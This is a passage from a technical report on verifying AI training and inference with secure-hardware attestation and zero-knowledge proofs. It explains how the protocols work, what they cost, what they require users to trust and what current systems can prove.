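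| *OVIG* | No | Most of a committee | Data, starting and final weights, and selected checkpoints |

Most of these systems are for clients who pay someone else to train a model. The client owns the data and will own the weights, so it can decide whether to show them to an auditor. With a frontier model, the developer owns both, and the people who want the training checked are regulators, rivals or the public. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method works for a closed model only if the developer is willing to show the auditor the weights.

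Checking fewer steps protects much of the data but does little to protect the model. To repeat even one step, an auditor needs all the weights that step uses, and a checkpoint from late in training is almost as valuable as the finished model. If the auditor agreed to check only early steps, the developer could cheat in later ones without being caught.

Liu and Sharma's method keeps the training data and the training program private, because the repeats happen on the trainer's own machines. But the verifier receives the final weights, which a developer of an unreleased model would want to keep secret. The developer could instead let an auditor repeat the steps inside a protected chip that releases only the result, if both sides trust the chip.

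## What can secure hardware attest about a training run?

Secure hardware can attest that a certain program ran on a genuine chip, and which files the program read and produced. The developer can keep the files private because the signed statement contains only their hashes. The verifier doesn't repeat any training, so rounding differences between chips don't matter.

The secure hardware used for attestation is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the operating system never gets. It can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement of which code the TEE is running. TEEs existed only on CPUs until Nvidia added them to its H100 GPU, which made them practical for training large models.

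### How a chip vouches for a program

An Nvidia GPU can't do this alone. It needs an Intel or AMD processor running a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE big enough for a whole operating system. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, designed an attestation protocol for an Intel processor with an H100. In outline, attestation on such a machine works like this:

1. The maker gives each chip a secret key for signing and certifies the public key that others use to check the signatures. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, report that Nvidia burns a unique identity key into every H100 during manufacture, and that the chip signs its reports with another key derived from its built-in secrets.
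2. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. Someone outside sends a challenge, such as a new random number, along with the request to train or test a model.
4. The program does the work and hashes its inputs and outputs.
5. The processor produces a signed report containing the measurement, the challenge and the hashes.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificates. It also checks that the challenge is the right one, that the measurement belongs to a program it accepts, and that the hashes match the files the developer has committed to.

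Without the challenge, a developer could resend an old report. The GPU also signs a report on its own firmware and settings, which becomes part of the evidence. Without the GPU's report, the owner could plug in an ordinary GPU and tamper with its results.

### Linking one stage to the next

A finished model usually comes out of several jobs, often on different machines. If each job runs in a TEE, the verifier can use the hashes to connect the reports. Here is an example with short, made-up hashes:

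| Stage | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Raw text (3c81) | Prepared text (9e07) |
| Training | Prepared text (9e07), settings (51ba) | Base model (d4f2) |
| Fine-tuning | Base model (d4f2), sample conversations (0a96) | Final model (77c5) |

The prepared text has the same hash in the first two reports, so the developer trained on exactly the text that data preparation produced. The base model's hash connects training to fine-tuning in the same way. A report on a test of model 77c5 could extend the chain.

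Jia and colleagues also wanted to link fine-tuned models to the models they came from, but each extra training log was another chance for an honest developer to fail verification. Attested chains don't have this problem because nobody has to reproduce the training, and an unchanged file always has the same hash.

The chain starts with the raw text, which hash 3c81 identifies, but the hash does not show what the text contains or where it came from. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines attestations with certificates from organisations that the verifier trusts, which can vouch for a dataset's origin or quality. A company could also use the gate proposed in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* to check the evidence automatically before letting a model or dataset into training, fine-tuning or deployment.

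### Systems built for machine learning

Many developers publish a model card, a short document describing a model's training, test results and limitations. Readers normally have to trust the developer to fill it in honestly. Laminator fills in parts of the card with attested statements. A script inside the TEE measures a property, such as the proportion of women in a dataset or the accuracy of a model, and the processor signs the result together with the relevant hashes. Duddu and colleagues say this works for any property that can be expressed in Python code.

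Laminator was tested on an Intel processor without a GPU. The largest model had 14.7 million parameters and took almost 11 hours to train. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, and practically nothing for the larger models. The baseline was training that already ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so these figures exclude any slowdown from the TEE itself.

Training data for large language models often doesn't fit in protected memory, so the program has to read it from an ordinary disk, which the machine's owner controls. If the program hashed the whole dataset at the start, the owner could change a record before the program read it again for training. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by hashing each record when the program uses it.

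Training reads the records in random order, so the combined hash can't depend on the order. The attested program turns each record and its position in the dataset into a large number, then multiplies the numbers together, which gives the same product in any order. It keeps only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime, so the result doesn't grow. Including the position stops the owner from supplying record 12 when the program requests record 7. But the combined hash doesn't show the order in which the data was used in training, so a verifier who cares about the order has to trust that the attested program chose it as declared.

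The researchers trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on one H100 in about seven hours. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) by training a small set of extra weights. Hashing records from disk made training 5.9% slower and fine-tuning 1.4% slower. The signatures took about a second. Data preparation took 60% longer because it does little work on each record, so hashing is a large part of the total. These slowdowns are relative to a machine that already had its protections switched on.

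### What the protection costs

The protections hardly affect calculations inside a GPU. They slow down communication, because the hardware has to encrypt everything that travels between chips.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from confidential computing on Nvidia's newer B200 by running the same jobs on the same machine with the protections on and off. Their single-GPU tests only ran finished models, which slowed by anywhere from under 1% to 39%, depending mostly on whether the software made the GPU wait for encrypted transfers. The protections also slow the loading of weights. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100, which handled 45% to 70% more requests with the protections off. Training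 on one GPU should suffer much less from this, because the weights can usually stay in GPU memory.

GPUs that train a model together also have to exchange gradients at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted the encryption and decryption this adds. The largest model tested, GPT-2-XL, needs 142 exchanges per step. If n GPUs pass the data around in a ring, each exchange takes 4 × (n − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption, so four GPUs need 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 rounds per step. Training became almost 42 times slower. Bundling the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown to about three times.

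However, Nvidia hadn't released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own software. Asad and Grunseid later used Nvidia's actual system and found much smaller slowdowns:

| Training job | Hardware | Time compared with unprotected training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, standard settings | 4 GPUs, imitated encryption | 41.6 times |
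| GPT-2-XL, bundled exchanges | 4 GPUs, imitated encryption | 3.0 times |
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 1.13 times |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 1.24 times |
| About 43 billion parameters, only some active at a time | 8 B200s | 1.11 times |

The models and the ways of dividing the work differ too, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The B200 figures are still the better guide to the slowdown a developer would see today. A slowdown of 11% to 13% is far smaller than the one caused by exact reproducibility, which made Open-1B's training several times slower.

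These jobs of 41 and 43 billion parameters seem to be the largest that anyone has measured on protected GPUs, but they were speed tests on a single machine, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues did produce signed reports about the data and the model, but their largest jobs ran on one GPU. They leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

Training on many machines will probably be slower still. Network equipment normally reads GPU memory directly, but Nvidia's protected mode blocks this, so data sent between GPUs on different machines has to pass through both machines' processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the resulting slowdown. They expect a new standard for connecting devices securely to make the longer route unnecessary, but their equipment didn't support it yet.

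A developer can also avoid protected GPUs. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider fine-tunes at full speed on ordinary chips and commits to intermediate results, and a TEE on an ordinary processor later repeats parts of the work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model and the random numbers inside such a TEE, sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted GPU, and checks a random sample of the results. Both designs replay some of the developer's work without showing an auditor the weights. But they again have the limits of sampling, and they probably also need a tolerance for small numerical differences, since processors and GPUs round differently.

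### Who and what the verifier has to trust

Trusting a signed report requires trusting the chip's maker, which installs the signing key and writes the firmware that controls its use. A dishonest maker, or anyone who stole the right keys, could produce validly signed reports for training that never happened. This risk might be acceptable to a company renting computers, but a government may be unwilling to rely on chips from a rival country. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of using chips to verify international agreements.

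Outsiders also can't inspect much of the system. Gu and colleagues, mostly at IBM, tried to reconstruct how the H100's protections work. Most of the relevant software is closed, so they intercepted messages between components and compared them with Nvidia's patents and talks. They couldn't establish for certain which part of the chip produces the attestation, because Nvidia named one component in a talk and another in its patents. They also point out that the processor's virtual machine controls the GPU, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protections undermines Nvidia's too.

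The measurement in an attestation shows which program ran, but somebody still has to read the code to find out what it does. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. An attestation can confirm that the developer ran a program meant to do this, but the program may add the noise incorrectly. Similarly, a program called "proof of training" might hash the declared dataset and then train on a second one that it leaves out of the report.

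Laminator relies on an endorser, a trusted party that certifies which claims each program may make. A frontier developer would have to let the endorser review its training code, which it probably wants to keep secret, and review it again whenever the code changed. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a formal proof tool to check that their protocol resists forged and replayed reports, but the proof assumes that the hardware works as described and doesn't cover mistakes in a training program.

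### When the suspect owns the machine

Researchers have defeated deployed trusted execution environments (TEEs) through physical access and side channels, which are unintended leaks of information from a running chip. How much these attacks matter depends on who has the machine.

Hardware makers developed these protections mainly for cloud computing, where a customer runs a program on someone else's computer and wants to keep the data private. They designed the protections to guard against software that has taken control of the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) isn't inherently secure against physical attack, so a verifier has to assess the machine's surroundings separately from the attestation. Cloud companies can help because they guard their buildings and have reputations to protect.

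A developer that trains on its own machines, by contrast, is the party the verifier suspects, and it can examine the hardware for as long as it likes with no guard to stop it. If it extracted a signing key, it could forge attestation reports, not just read someone's data.

Nvidia's threat model assumes a fairly powerful attacker who, according to Gu and colleagues, may control the host computer, interfere with traffic between the processor and the GPU, and even remove the GPU. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip itself and, according to Lee and colleagues, side channels. Gu and colleagues note that these physical attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which offers some protection, but a developer with thousands of chips could sacrifice a few.

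Renting chips from an independent cloud company would keep the developer away from the hardware. The verifier would then have to trust the cloud company not to help the developer cheat, and that trust may be hard to justify if the developer is a government or a major investor in the cloud company.

### Chips designed for verification

A better answer might be hardware that both sides design and inspect from the start. Baker and colleagues want open designs for hardware features that load only approved software, protect running programs, and resist tampering. Experts from rival countries could study the designs before anyone built them. Baker and colleagues also want a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design, since a factory could otherwise add a hidden weakness.

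Purpose-built chips would still need software that can identify what a training program is doing even when its author has tried to disguise it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. If it can be solved, they think features inside the chip could eventually be less error-prone than any other method they consider. They also discuss monitoring the traffic between existing chips with separate devices, which might be easier to add to data centres that are already running.

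They expect the hardware methods to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress, so any deployment date is a guess. Engineers would have to finish the designs, rivals to vet them, and the makers of leading AI chips to adopt them. Data centres might then have to replace the insecure chips they already own. This would presumably take years, whereas developers can already buy GPUs with Nvidia's protections.

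## How does a zero-knowledge proof of a neural network computation work?

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer ran a committed model correctly, regardless of the chip used, without revealing the weights. The prover writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, and the verifier checks the equations at random points instead of repeating the work. Most existing systems prove inference, the running of a trained model on an input. A single layer, consisting of a matrix multiplication followed by a non-linear function, illustrates all the main steps.

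### Turning a layer into whole numbers

Proof systems usually work on arithmetic circuits, which are computations made of additions and multiplications in a finite field. The simplest kind of finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. The computer divides the result of each operation by p and keeps only the remainder. If p = 97, then 90 + 10 = 3, and 96 acts as −1 because 96 + 1 = 0.

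A network's weights are decimals, so the prover multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds them. With a scale of 4, the weights 0.52, −0.26, −0.74 and 0.98 become 2, −1, −3 and 4. Suppose the layer receives two tokens, with two numbers for each. In the matrices below, each inner bracket is a row:

- inputs A = [[1, 2], [3, 1]]
- weights B = [[2, −1], [−3, 4]]
- product C = AB = [[−4, 7], [3, 1]]

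The prime has to be large enough that no result wraps around. In a field with p = 97, for example, 101 and 4 are the same number, so a dishonest prover could swap one for the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that uses a prime near 2^31 because numbers of that size are fast to compute with. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, so Solberg had to prove limits on the numbers at every step.

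The prover commits to the weights once, before it receives any requests. For each input, it runs the integer version of the model and commits to the intermediate values (here A, C and the layer's output). The verifier picks its random numbers only after this, so the prover can't adjust those values to suit the random numbers.

### Checking a product without repeating it

The verifier could check C = AB by multiplying the matrices again, but this would take as much work as the original computation. Freivalds' check, which dates from the 1970s, is much faster. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares Cr with A(Br). For r = (5, 2):

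- Br = (8, −7)
- A(Br) = (−6, 17)
- Cr = (−6, 17)

If the prover had changed the 7 in C to an 8, Cr would be (−4, 17) and the check would fail. The altered C would pass only if the second number in r were 0, which has a 1 in 97 chance. For any wrong C, however small the error, the chance of passing is at most 1/p. By contrast, spot checks usually miss a single false item among millions.

Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while verifying the product with Freivalds' check takes 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

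But 50 million is still a lot for one of the hundreds of products in a large model, and the verifier would need to see the weights.

### Sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol removes most of the verifier's remaining work. First, the verifier picks another random vector, s, and uses it to combine the rows. The claim C = AB then becomes

s · (Cr) = (sA) · (Br)

The left side is a single number. The right side multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. (In practice, the verifier builds s and r from about a dozen random numbers each, so it never has to write them out.)

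Suppose a layer with four inputs gives the vectors a = (1, 2, 3, 1) and b = (2, 1, 1, 4). The prover claims that the products of their matching entries add up to 11. The verifier can't see the vectors. This example uses ordinary whole numbers instead of remainders so that it's easier to follow.

1. The prover draws a straight line from each entry in the first half of a vector to the matching entry in the second half. For a, the lines are 1 + 2t and 2 − t. For b, they are 2 − t and 1 + 3t. At t = 0 they give the first half, and at t = 1 the second.
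2. It multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends the verifier g(t) = 4 + 8t − 5t².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 7 = 11. It then picks a random t, say 3, and calculates g(3) = −17.
4. At t = 3, the prover's lines give the shorter vectors (7, −1) and (−1, 10). The prover now has to show that their products add up to −17.
5. It repeats the procedure and sends h(t) = −7 + 85t − 88t². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −7 − 10 = −17, picks t = 2 and calculates h(2) = −189.
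6. The vectors have shrunk to two single numbers, −9 and 21. The verifier checks that −9 × 21 = −189.

If the prover had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false g, such as 5 + 8t − 6t², which passes the first check because 5 + 7 = 12. But this agrees with the true g only at t = 1 and t = −1. For any other t, the prover must defend another false claim, and in the end the two single numbers won't multiply to the right result. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, so the prover's chance of getting away with a false claim is at most 2/p in each round.

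Vectors with 4,096 entries take 12 rounds, so the total chance of error is at most 24/p. This bound is negligible when p is a 256-bit prime, but it is about one in 90 million when p is near 2^31, which is too high for cryptography. Provers that use small primes therefore draw their random numbers from a larger field built on top of the small one.

The verifier does only a few multiplications per round. The prover goes through all the remaining entries in each round, but their number halves every time. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the prover's time grows with n² for each matrix operation, while proof size and verification time grow only with the logarithm of n. In addition to generating the proof, the prover has to compute the matrix product.

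Peng and colleagues point out that sumcheck suits neural networks because they consist of layers. Sumcheck reduces a claim about one layer's output to a claim about that layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's output, so the proof can work backwards from the model's answer to the original text.

### The table for the non-linear function

ReLU, a common non-linear function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. This is awkward in a finite field because −4 and 93 are the same number when p = 97. The layer also has to divide by 4 and round, because the weights were scaled up by 4.

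Provers handle both with a table of every permitted input and its correct output. In the example, the table maps −4 to 0, 7 to 2, 3 to 1 and 1 to 0, so the layer's output is [[0, 2], [1, 0]]. The prover then has to show that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

One widely used method packs each pair into a single number and compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the prover looked up 3, 5 and 3. It commits to how often it used each entry: twice, never and once. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and the prover shows that

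1/(7 − 3) + 1/(7 − 5) + 1/(7 − 3) = 2/(7 − 3) + 0/(7 − 4) + 1/(7 − 5)

Both sides equal 1. If the prover had looked up 6, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain a fraction that the right side can't contain. The two sides could then be equal for only a few choices of the random number. The prover uses sumcheck again to add up the fractions, so the verifier doesn't have to process each one.

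This works only if there are fewer lookups than p, because counts can also wrap around. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 700 billion lookups for a 16,384-token text, far more than 2^31, so Solberg splits them into separate groups.

### Opening the commitments

Sumcheck ended with two numbers, −9 and 21. Each is a weighted sum of all the entries in a matrix, with coefficients that depend on the verifier's random choices. The verifier must confirm that these sums come from the matrices the prover committed to. A Merkle tree alone would not help, because it lets the prover open individual entries but not a sum of all of them.

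Some provers use commitments that are weighted sums of points on an elliptic curve, which lets them prove what the hidden numbers add up to. Others expand the data with an error-correcting code and put the result in a Merkle tree. With the code in Sable, changing a single weight changes more than half of the expanded data, so each random check has a more than 50% chance of finding the change.

A proof that doesn't connect the weight values to the claim would be almost useless. Xia and colleagues changed the weights in a reworked version of zkLLM, a public prover, and the proof still passed because the code didn't make this connection.

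Most systems turn this exchange of messages into a file that anyone can check later. To do so, the prover replaces each of the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything it has sent up to that point. The prover can't predict the hash before it fixes those messages.

The messages in sumcheck depend on the weights, so they reveal a little about them. A zero-knowledge system adds random masks to hide this information. Sable doesn't use masks, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

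### Why proving is slow

The proof saves the verifier work but requires more from the prover. The proving overhead is the work needed to produce a proof divided by the work needed to run the computation it proves. When Xia and colleagues tested zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer normally on the same chip.

Part of the reason is that AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while provers based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits. If a chip splits two of these numbers into 32-bit pieces and multiplies each piece of one by each piece of the other, one multiplication takes 64 smaller ones, plus the steps to find the remainder. Newer provers use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, which fit into one or two 32-bit pieces. Until recently, none of these provers used tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that perform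 most AI computation.

The prover also has to keep intermediate values that a normal run would discard. In Sable, proving the computation of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on a 16,384-token text requires a record of about 600 billion numbers, which would take up 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Sable instead handles one layer at a time and recalculates numbers when it needs them again.

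The prover then has to commit to this record, either by encoding and hashing every number in it or by combining the numbers with points on a curve. Xia and colleagues cite a test in which a server processor took 463 seconds to commit to 268 million numbers and prove a claim about them.

They expected commitments to take up most of the time, but found that the slowest part depends on the prover and the length of the text:

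| Prover | What it proved | Largest measured share of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments, 36% |
| zkLLM | One layer, 2,048 tokens | Recalculating intermediate values, 44% |
| ZKTorch | A small part of a network | Making commitments, 56% |
| Expander | One block of a language model | Sumcheck, 80–85% |

This makes proving hard to speed up, because improving one part can save no more than the time that part took. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM that should have helped, but proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some of the changes made it slower. Longer texts take somewhat less time per token. Doubling the number of tokens increased zkLLM's proving time by only 42%, probably because part of the work depends on the weights and not on the text.

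Memory often determines whether a proof is possible. DeepProve, another prover, needed 260 GB of RAM, in addition to GPU memory, to prove the computation for a 1,024-token text by a 270-million-parameter model whose weights take up about half a gigabyte. It crashed on a GPU with 40 GB of memory but worked on one with 80 GB. None of the configurations Xia and colleagues tried worked for a 7-billion-parameter model.

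### From small networks to 400 billion parameters

A language model generates text one token at a time, but a prover can recompute the model's predictions at every position in a single pass over the finished text. A single pass is therefore the natural unit for comparing these systems.

zkCNN introduced a version of sumcheck for image-recognition networks in 2021. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, first released in October 2022, presented the first practical method for networks that classify ordinary photographs. In January 2023, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Intelligence*, compared zkCNN with five general-purpose proof systems on small networks. One network took about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove with zkCNN's method, or 75 times as long, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. ZKML (2024) made proofs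 of inference easier to build by converting models into circuits automatically.

zkLLM (2024) made a much larger jump, to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It needed 803 seconds for a single pass over 2,048 tokens. Several later systems proved smaller models but ran on ordinary processors or covered more of the task. zkGPT proves one pass of GPT-2, while DeepProve and zkAgent prove a whole generated text at once.

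| System | Largest model proved | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 1.5 | Processor only |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 | Processor only |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | 3.3 | Processor only |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | One H100 GPU |
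| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

The table gives only a rough idea of progress because the models, hardware and security levels differ. Solberg finds that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, though Sable ran on a newer GPU.

Some reported speeds are projections, including NanoZK's figure of about 68 seconds per block at GPT-2's width of 768. Its developers measured complete blocks only up to a width of 128. The time for attention, one component of a block, rose from 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 to 184 seconds at 256.

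The figure of 53 tokens per second comes from *Proving LLMs at scale*, a 2026 blog post by the start-up Attestable. According to noze, which quotes the post, this speed was measured on a single text of 16,000 tokens, the longest the prover supports. At that speed, the proof would take about five minutes. The proof covers a version of Gemma 4 that rounds its matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers and does the non-linear steps in floating point, the format ordinary AI software uses. Checking a proof takes less than a second. The post doesn't name the proof system or explain why a false claim couldn't pass, so outsiders can't yet judge how secure the system is.

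FlashProve can be examined much more closely, because Anthropic published the code along with its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Anthropic wants users to be able to check which model answered them, and suggests that such proofs could also help to verify agreements on the pace of AI development. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, which keeps the work manageable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

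- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is enough for about 16 million requests.
- A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB, and a verifier needs about 17 seconds to check it.
- The overhead per GPU is about 72 times the cost of running the model with fast, widely used software, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

A company that proved every reply would therefore need roughly 70 to 90 extra GPUs for each one that serves its users. That is far too expensive for everyday use but might be affordable for occasional audits. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

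The systems also differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one after a given text. It doesn't check the random sampling usually used to generate replies, and it still passes if a provider cuts a reply short. Sable checks every token, the random sampling and the point where the reply ends, but it isn't zero-knowledge and its proofs are several times larger.

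### The model that is proved and the model that runs

Most of these proofs cover an integer copy of a model, while users normally get answers from a floating-point version. In the small example above, the integer layer gave outputs of 0, 2, 1 and 0, where the original weights would have given 0, 1.70, 0.82 and 0.20. Real provers use much finer scales, but some difference remains, and it can change which token the model picks, after which every later token may differ too.

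Solberg's solution is to serve users the integer model itself, so that the proof covers exactly what ran. On a standard collection of text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. If the mismatches were independent, only about 5% of 20-token replies would match the original completely. The loss of ability seems small, though. Integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and a test of school mathematics. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit version at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

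*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to leave the provider's normal software unchanged. If a provider serves a floating-point model but proves an integer version, the two will sometimes disagree, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof. A missing proof can also reveal something about the hidden calculation, since it shows that the two versions disagreed on that input.

Song's system commits to the real weights and number formats, records values while the model runs, and later proves a random sample of the calculations. Each sampled result only has to be within a certain distance of the correct one. The check starts from the values the provider recorded, so rounding errors can't build up from one block to the next. Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning restarts from saved checkpoints for the same reason. In tests on five models, Song's system accepted all of the roughly 1.85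 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication.

The guarantee is much weaker than that of a full proof. With the default setting of 315 samples, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that the common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation and would be caught. That is a reasonable argument for a customer worried about a lazy provider, though less so for a regulator worried about a determined one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves work by sampling, but Song notes that it still proves an integer copy and that its prototype isn't zero-knowledge.

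Approximate sumcheck, which cryptographers proposed in 2025, changes the protocol so that the verifier accepts each round if g(0) + g(1) is close enough to the claimed total, rather than exactly equal to it. This makes it possible to prove approximate arithmetic more directly. However, errors can grow from round to round, and a successful proof shows only that the result is close to the correct one. A dishonest prover could introduce as much error as the verifier allows, as forgers did with proof-of-learning, so the permitted error has to be too small to matter.

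### What the cryptography rests on

Sumcheck needs no unproven assumption about what a prover can compute, but the commitments and the use of hashes to replace the verifier's random choices both rely on such assumptions.

zkLLM and DeepProve use commitments based on elliptic curves. These are secure only if nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem, the discrete logarithm, on the curve. Someone who could solve it could open the same commitment to different sets of weights and prove false claims. A large quantum computer would be able to do this. DeepProve's type of commitment also needs a one-time setup with secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

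FlashProve and Sable instead use hash functions, which are plausibly safe against quantum computers. Their main drawback is that the proofs are larger. When Xia and colleagues proved the same block of a language model with both kinds of commitment, the hash-based proof was about seven times larger, but took a third less time to produce and 60% less time to check. The hash-based version also used smaller numbers, which may explain some of the time saved. Commitments based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are newer. None of these four systems uses them, nor does any other large-model prover that Xia and colleagues tested.

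The quantum attack on certain lattice problems that Anthropic published in November 2026 therefore doesn't affect these provers, but the unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 might. Elliptic curves are the obvious worry, since they protect much of the internet. The two companies exempted the newer US standards, which rely on lattices and hashes. That is mildly reassuring for FlashProve and Sable, although their hash functions differ from those in the standards.

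A programming mistake could make the verifier accept a false proof even if the cryptography is sound. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that its protocol is sound and reveals nothing about the weights. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same answer as the fast one on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand.

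## Can a whole training run be proved in zero knowledge?

In principle, a developer can prove an entire training run, because training consists of arithmetic that a prover can write as equations. So far, this is practical only for very simple models. For deep networks, researchers mostly report the resources needed to prove one training step, and a run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. Some newer systems avoid proving every step by proving a property of the finished model.

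Cryptographers call both kinds of proof zero-knowledge proofs of training. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined the original kind. The developer commits to a model and a dataset, then proves that running a stated training algorithm on that dataset produces that model. The architecture, the step size and the number of steps are public. The weights and the data stay private, but the developer can later prove further facts about either, such as that the dataset contains certain examples.

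A proof like this would remove the main weaknesses of spot checks. It would cover every step, so a single false step would make it fail, and it would have no error tolerance for a forger to exploit. A developer couldn't train on 250 poisoned documents and leave them out of the committed dataset, because the proved steps would then produce different weights from the poisoned model's.

### What training adds to a single pass

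The small layer from the previous section shows the extra work. It had inputs A = [[1, 2], [3, 1]], weights B = [[2, −1], [−3, 4]] and product C = [[−4, 7], [3, 1]], followed by ReLU. This example skips the rescaling. During training, the next layer sends back a gradient for each output. Suppose these gradients are [[1, 2], [−1, 1]].

1. ReLU had turned the −4 into 0, so a small change to that number would not have affected the error. The prover therefore sets the gradient in that position to 0, which gives G = [[0, 2], [−1, 1]].
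2. It swaps the rows and columns of A and multiplies the result by G. This gives the gradient for the weights, [[−3, 5], [−1, 5]].
3. It multiplies G by B with its rows and columns swapped. This gives the gradient for the inputs, [[−2, 8], [−3, 7]], which goes back to the previous layer.
4. It updates the weights. With a step size of 0.1, they become [[2.3, −1.5], [−2.9, 3.5]].

A layer that needs one large matrix product to run needs three to train. Sumcheck can handle the extra products, but the updated weights are no longer whole numbers, so the prover has to rescale and round them, and prove that it did so correctly. The backward pass also needs the derivatives of the non-linear functions, which require more lookups. Adam, a common optimiser, adds two running averages for every weight and a division by the square root of one of them.

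The prover also has to show that each step begins with the weights and optimiser state that the previous step produced, and that each batch comes from the committed dataset in the declared order. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives this dependence on earlier steps, along with the length and randomness of training, as reasons training is much harder to prove than inference.

### From logistic regression to deep networks

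VeriML, from 2021, was an early attempt. Peng and colleagues report that it supported six kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks. But according to Liao, Wang and colleagues in *zkLoRA* (2025), it checked only snapshots of the training, so it didn't prove the whole process.

Garg and colleagues proved a whole training run for logistic regression, a simple model that gives a yes-or-no answer based on a weighted sum of its inputs. Their dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each.

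Garg and colleagues combined two kinds of proof. For the rounding, the prover simulates a group of people who do the calculation together, each holding a random-looking share of the numbers. The prover commits to a record of everything each person would see, and the verifier inspects a few of these records at random. A few records reveal nothing about the data, but they would probably expose a false calculation. These proofs are quick to make, but they are as long as the calculation itself, so the additions and multiplications use more compact proofs.

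The prover needed about an hour to check the data and another nine minutes to prove the training. The training took about one second, so the two steps together took roughly 4,200 times as long. The prover can reuse the data checks for another model, which would reduce the ratio to about 500. The verifier needed 27 seconds, and the proof was less than 350 MB. These times exclude a preparation phase that Garg and colleagues didn't measure. This was still progress, because an earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model had run out of memory on just 2,000 records.

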